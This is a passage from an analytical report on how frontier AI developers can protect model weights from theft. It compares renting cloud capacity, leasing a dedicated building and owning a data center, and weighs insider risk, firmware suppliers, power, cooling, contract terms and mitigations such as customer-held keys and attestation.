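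| Accelerator firmware | The chip's designer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Other server firmware | Makers of servers, BMCs and network cards | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cooling | Provider's suppliers | Unchanged | Unchanged | Moved |
| Grid power | The local utility | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Fiber | Carriers | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Fuel and turbines for on-site generation | None, if the grid supplies the site | New, if used | New, if used | New, if used |
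| Right to end the contract | Provider | Unchanged | Unchanged | Removed |
| Financing | Provider's lenders | Unchanged | New, if the developer borrows | New, if the developer borrows |

The marks assume that the developer has the whole building and does not rent out space. A dependency marked "unchanged" can still shift to a different company. In a leased building, for example, the landlord's guards replace the cloud provider's, but the developer still relies on guards it doesn't employ.

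Full ownership removes only two of the 13 dependencies. Four move to the developer's own staff or contractors, five stay the same, and up to two are new. Moving from a dedicated campus to a leased building changes protection against theft the most, because the developer takes over the work of the provider's administrators and technicians. Buying the building mainly adds control over its guards, cooling contractors and construction, and protects the developer from eviction.

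### Administrators, technicians and other tenants

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" at data centers that serve several customers. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator wants to protect its machines from malicious code that customers may run. These aims can conflict, because an operator that inspects its servers for malicious code may also be able to see the weights. A developer that administers its own servers is both the model's owner and the operator, so it doesn't have to settle that conflict with another company.

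Someone still has to administer the servers, so the table marks administrators as moved instead of removed. Suppose that 500 of a provider's employees and 200 of the developer's could each help copy the weights, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of secretly working for an attacker. The chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. If the developer runs the facility itself and needs only 100 more people, because it has one site instead of a worldwide cloud, the total drops to 300 people and the chance to about 26 percent.

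This advantage depends on careful hiring. If each of the 100 new employees had a 0.5 percent chance of working for an attacker, the total would return to about 50 percent. Anthropic expected its Fluidstack project to create about 800 permanent jobs. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so filling all those jobs itself would increase its staff by about 15 percent.

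The developer employs the server technicians itself whether it leases the building or owns the site, so it can vet them, have them work in pairs and decide who works on which shift. It still has to let in engineers from the equipment makers for some repairs.

A dedicated campus is enough to remove other tenants. Guo and Tomlinson warn that in a shared cloud, another customer's program might break out of its virtual machine or find data that the previous job left in an accelerator's memory. They also mention attacks through power and heat. But a dedicated campus may have had earlier users. Colossus 1, for example, was Grok's original cluster before Anthropic leased it. The tenant of a used cluster should therefore verify or reinstall the firmware.

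### Firmware and hardware suppliers

A developer that buys its servers still depends on the companies that write and sign their firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares common security standards with the needs of a data center that has one owner and one tenant and trains frontier models. The gaps it found included the management plane, firmware and the supply chain, and a landlord or another customer could not have caused them.

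An attacker who compromises part of the management plane may be able to spread across the whole cluster, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Accelerators, network cards and switches each add firmware to the trusted computing base. Few companies make this equipment, so even an owner that buys it directly has limited power to demand changes.

These are gaps in written standards, so they don't prove that any particular site is weak. The think tank considers the standards effective for their intended environments. It also expects security to become more complicated under other ownership models, which favors owning. But its analysis is good evidence that an owner can meet the usual standards and still have serious gaps.

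Certificates have the same limitation at a leased site. In *Colo Requirements* (2026), SF Compute, which supplies computing capacity, requires its landlords to hold certificates under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two of the standards that the think tank examined. A landlord could hold both and still not be ready to protect a site that stores frontier weights.

Buying directly gives a developer some useful rights. Thiergart and colleagues want acquisition contracts to specify the accelerator's security features. They also want the buyer to test a sample before accepting delivery, for instance to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware and block the host from their memory. The same security terms should bind the supplier's subcontractors. A cloud customer would have to persuade its provider to do this.

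A large provider may have more influence over chip makers than a developer does, because it places larger orders. Google and Amazon design some accelerators themselves, so they don't have to trust an outside designer for those chips, but a developer that rents the chips has to trust Google or Amazon as the designer.

Owning the data center also does not change where the chips come from. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic named its dependence on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as a significant vulnerability in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. This is chiefly an availability dependency, because a conflict over Taiwan would mainly threaten the supply of new accelerators, but a compromised factory could also threaten the confidentiality of the weights.

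### Power, fiber and cooling

A site depends on the same substation regardless of who owns it. An owner can negotiate directly with the utility, but must also deal with rules such as the Texas connection requirements itself.

In a leased building, the landlord usually supplies the backup systems. SF Compute requires generators that start within 30 seconds, batteries that supply power until then, spare cooling capacity, and a contract for refueling within 24 hours. If this equipment fails, the main threat is to availability. But the landlord also controls the badge readers, the mantrap and the visitor logs. SF Compute lists a locked cage for its own servers only as "nice-to-have". Its requirements are for a deployment of 1,024 accelerators, and a frontier developer would probably ask for much more.

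Every arrangement depends on carriers, but a developer with its own servers can install its own encryptors and bandwidth cap. It has to do so deliberately, because buyers ordinarily specify connections for speed. SF Compute, which sells general computing, reasonably asks for two 100 Gbit/s connections without restrictions or metering. At their combined rate, a one-terabyte model would leave the building in 40 seconds, so the same specification would not suit a site that relies on a cap to protect its weights.

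An owner chooses the cooling contractors and can refuse them remote access or keep their equipment on a separate network. A tenant has to negotiate for this or keep its own network disconnected from the landlord's control network. Both still need the manufacturer for parts and difficult repairs.

### Swapping the grid for gas

Some companies reduce their reliance on the grid by generating power on site. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity for data centers that secure their own main power supply. It estimates that renewable sources will provide less than 20 percent of the energy from current proposals by 2032. Many of these plants may never be built, but the plans suggest that on-site generation usually runs on gas.

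A site that leaves the grid swaps the utility for a gas supplier, a pipeline company and a turbine maker. It also loses access to the grid's many other power plants. Suppose a 1 GW site needs ten turbines of 100 MW each, and each turbine is out of service 5 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the site would be short of power for the following share of the year:

| Turbines installed | Chance of a shortfall at any moment | Hours short per year |
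|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | About 3,500 |
| 12 | 2.0% | About 170 |
| 14 | 0.04% | About 4 |

The site would need four spare turbines to reduce shortfalls to a few hours a year, but the spares wouldn't help if the gas pipeline failed. Keeping a grid connection as well would make the supply more reliable, but the developer would then depend on both the utility and the gas supplier.

On-site generation makes little difference to confidentiality. If the site has no utility connection, the utility can't measure its power draw, but that measurement could reveal very little about the weights. A turbine maker that wants remote access for maintenance creates the same risk as a cooling supplier, so its connection also has to stay off the servers' management network.

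### The right to end the contract

A landlord or provider can threaten availability by ending the contract. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings about their agreements. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, which it can first give in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic could therefore lose the first block of capacity by early April and the second by the end of May.

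Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that these agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion and run into 2029. That gives SpaceXAI a strong reason to continue, but 90 days is very short compared with the years it can take to build a large data center. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its other sites might not be able to cover the loss of a large facility.

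Nobody can evict a developer from a site it owns outright, but few developers can pay for one without borrowing. Anthropic took a $35 billion loan, with Google's backing, to lease chips at five data centers, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina cites. A lender or leasing company that takes back servers after a default might get the drives inside them. The financing contract should therefore let the developer remove or wipe every drive before the servers are taken.

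### A company's own employees

Every arrangement leaves the developer dependent on its own employees. The theft case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, illustrates this because Google runs its own data centers and designs its own accelerators. The speaker in *Security* was apparently referring to this case when she said that an engineer had left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. She noted that most people regard Google as a leader in security.

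The case shows that a company can own its buildings, servers and chip designs and still lose valuable secrets to an employee. The documents concerned chip designs, so the case does not show that an employee could have taken a model's weights.

Anthropic's prospectus lists similar risks, including that attackers could apply for jobs under false identities or pressure existing employees to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer that takes over a site has to fill many more jobs, which gives false applicants more chances to get in. Guards and technicians who used to work for the provider become the developer's own insider risk.

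### Ownership against a large provider's expertise

The best security argument for ownership is that it can end the operator's standing access to the servers. This matters especially when the operator is a competitor. SpaceXAI trains its own models, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that its major cloud providers also compete with it. Anthropic's main concern there is that they might favor their own products. Nobody has reported that any of them tried to copy Anthropic's weights, and a provider caught doing so would risk its whole business. But a rival's employee who wanted the weights could get them more easily from a server the rival administers.

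Ownership also lets a developer build for needs it doesn't have yet. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the slowest work, such as shielding the rooms, is already done. A developer that owns the site can pay for that work in advance without asking anyone else to share the cost.

A developer can have security features built into a site it doesn't own if it signs a contract early enough. Theseus has agreed to tailor each site to Anthropic's computing needs, and the same kind of agreement could include mantraps and shielding. A developer that leases an existing site, such as Colossus 1, has far less choice. Thiergart and colleagues thank Fluidstack's chief information security officer for contributing to the SL5 standard. This suggests that at least one provider takes such requirements seriously, though it is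 not evidence that the provider's sites meet them.

A large provider may, however, be better at security than a developer. It can spread the cost of specialists across thousands of customers and learn from attacks on any of them. Amazon and Google also put security chips they designed into their servers, so they rely less on the BMC and motherboard makers to check firmware. A developer that builds its own site with standard commercial servers may have to give up that protection.

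Developers may not be ready to run their own facilities. In May 2025, *Security* estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3 and that some were much lower. This informal estimate is now more than a year old, but a developer at SL2 would probably make its weights easier to steal if it moved them from a well-run cloud to a site it had just learned to operate.

Large providers make serious mistakes too, as Microsoft's use of poorly qualified "digital escorts" showed. Their size also means more administrators may have access. A small developer worried about criminals is probably safer in a good public cloud. For a developer that expects a state to spend years recruiting insiders, taking over administration is worth the effort, provided the developer can hire and vet the staff first.

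### Reducing trust without buying the site

Even developers that want to own their sites will be renting for years. Anthropic has committed to about $450 billion of cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. While they rent, developers can remove some of the provider's access by contract or technical means.

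| Measure | Whose access it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-held keys | Provider's staff who can copy stored weights | Weights in use on a server |
| Attestation with confidential computing | Provider's remote administrators | Physical attacks on the server, and malicious firmware from its maker |
| Tenant-controlled management network | Provider's administrators who use the BMCs | Technicians at the rack, and malicious firmware from its maker |
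| Dedicated staff | Technicians and contractors whom the developer hasn't approved | The approved technicians, who still work for the provider |

Customer-held keys, which the developer keeps on its own key-management server, are the easiest to adopt. Someone who forces the provider to hand over the stored model still needs the developer's key to decrypt it. The developer can also withdraw the key during a dispute, which stops new servers from loading the model. Customer-held keys do not protect weights that a server has already decrypted.

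Confidential computing with attestation closes part of that gap, mainly by protecting against administrators who connect remotely. The developer should also run the server that checks the attestations, because a provider that controlled that server could approve its own altered software.

A tenant-controlled management network transfers one of the six powers to the developer without changing who owns anything. The provider connects the BMCs to a network that only the developer's administrators can enter, then gives those administrators the BMC passwords. The provider's technicians still replace failed parts, but they have to ask the developer to restart a server or update its firmware. Repairs take longer, and the provider can no longer check its machines for malicious firmware, so it will want to reinstall all the firmware when the contract ends. The arrangement is practical on a dedicated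 campus, but hardly in a public cloud, where servers pass from one customer to another.

The provider can assign dedicated staff, who are named technicians vetted by the developer to work only at the developer's site. The contract should require the same vetting of subcontractors, or an unknown firm may end up doing the work, as at Daejeon. The technicians' employer still sets their pay and decides their promotions, so a determined provider could pressure them. The developer can reduce this risk by having one of its own employees present whenever someone opens a server.

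These measures work much better together. An administrator who can read the weights from a running server doesn't need the customer-held keys, and an unsupervised technician can attach an interposer even if the management network is closed. A dedicated campus with all four measures would protect the weights almost as well as a leased building with the developer's own servers and staff. However, the provider would still own the machines and would get them back when the developer left. If every drive held only ciphertext, the developer could destroy its keys before leaving. Otherwise it would have to wipe or remove each drive within the notice period, which at Colossus 1 could mean clearing the drives of a cluster with more than 220,000 accelerators in 90 days.
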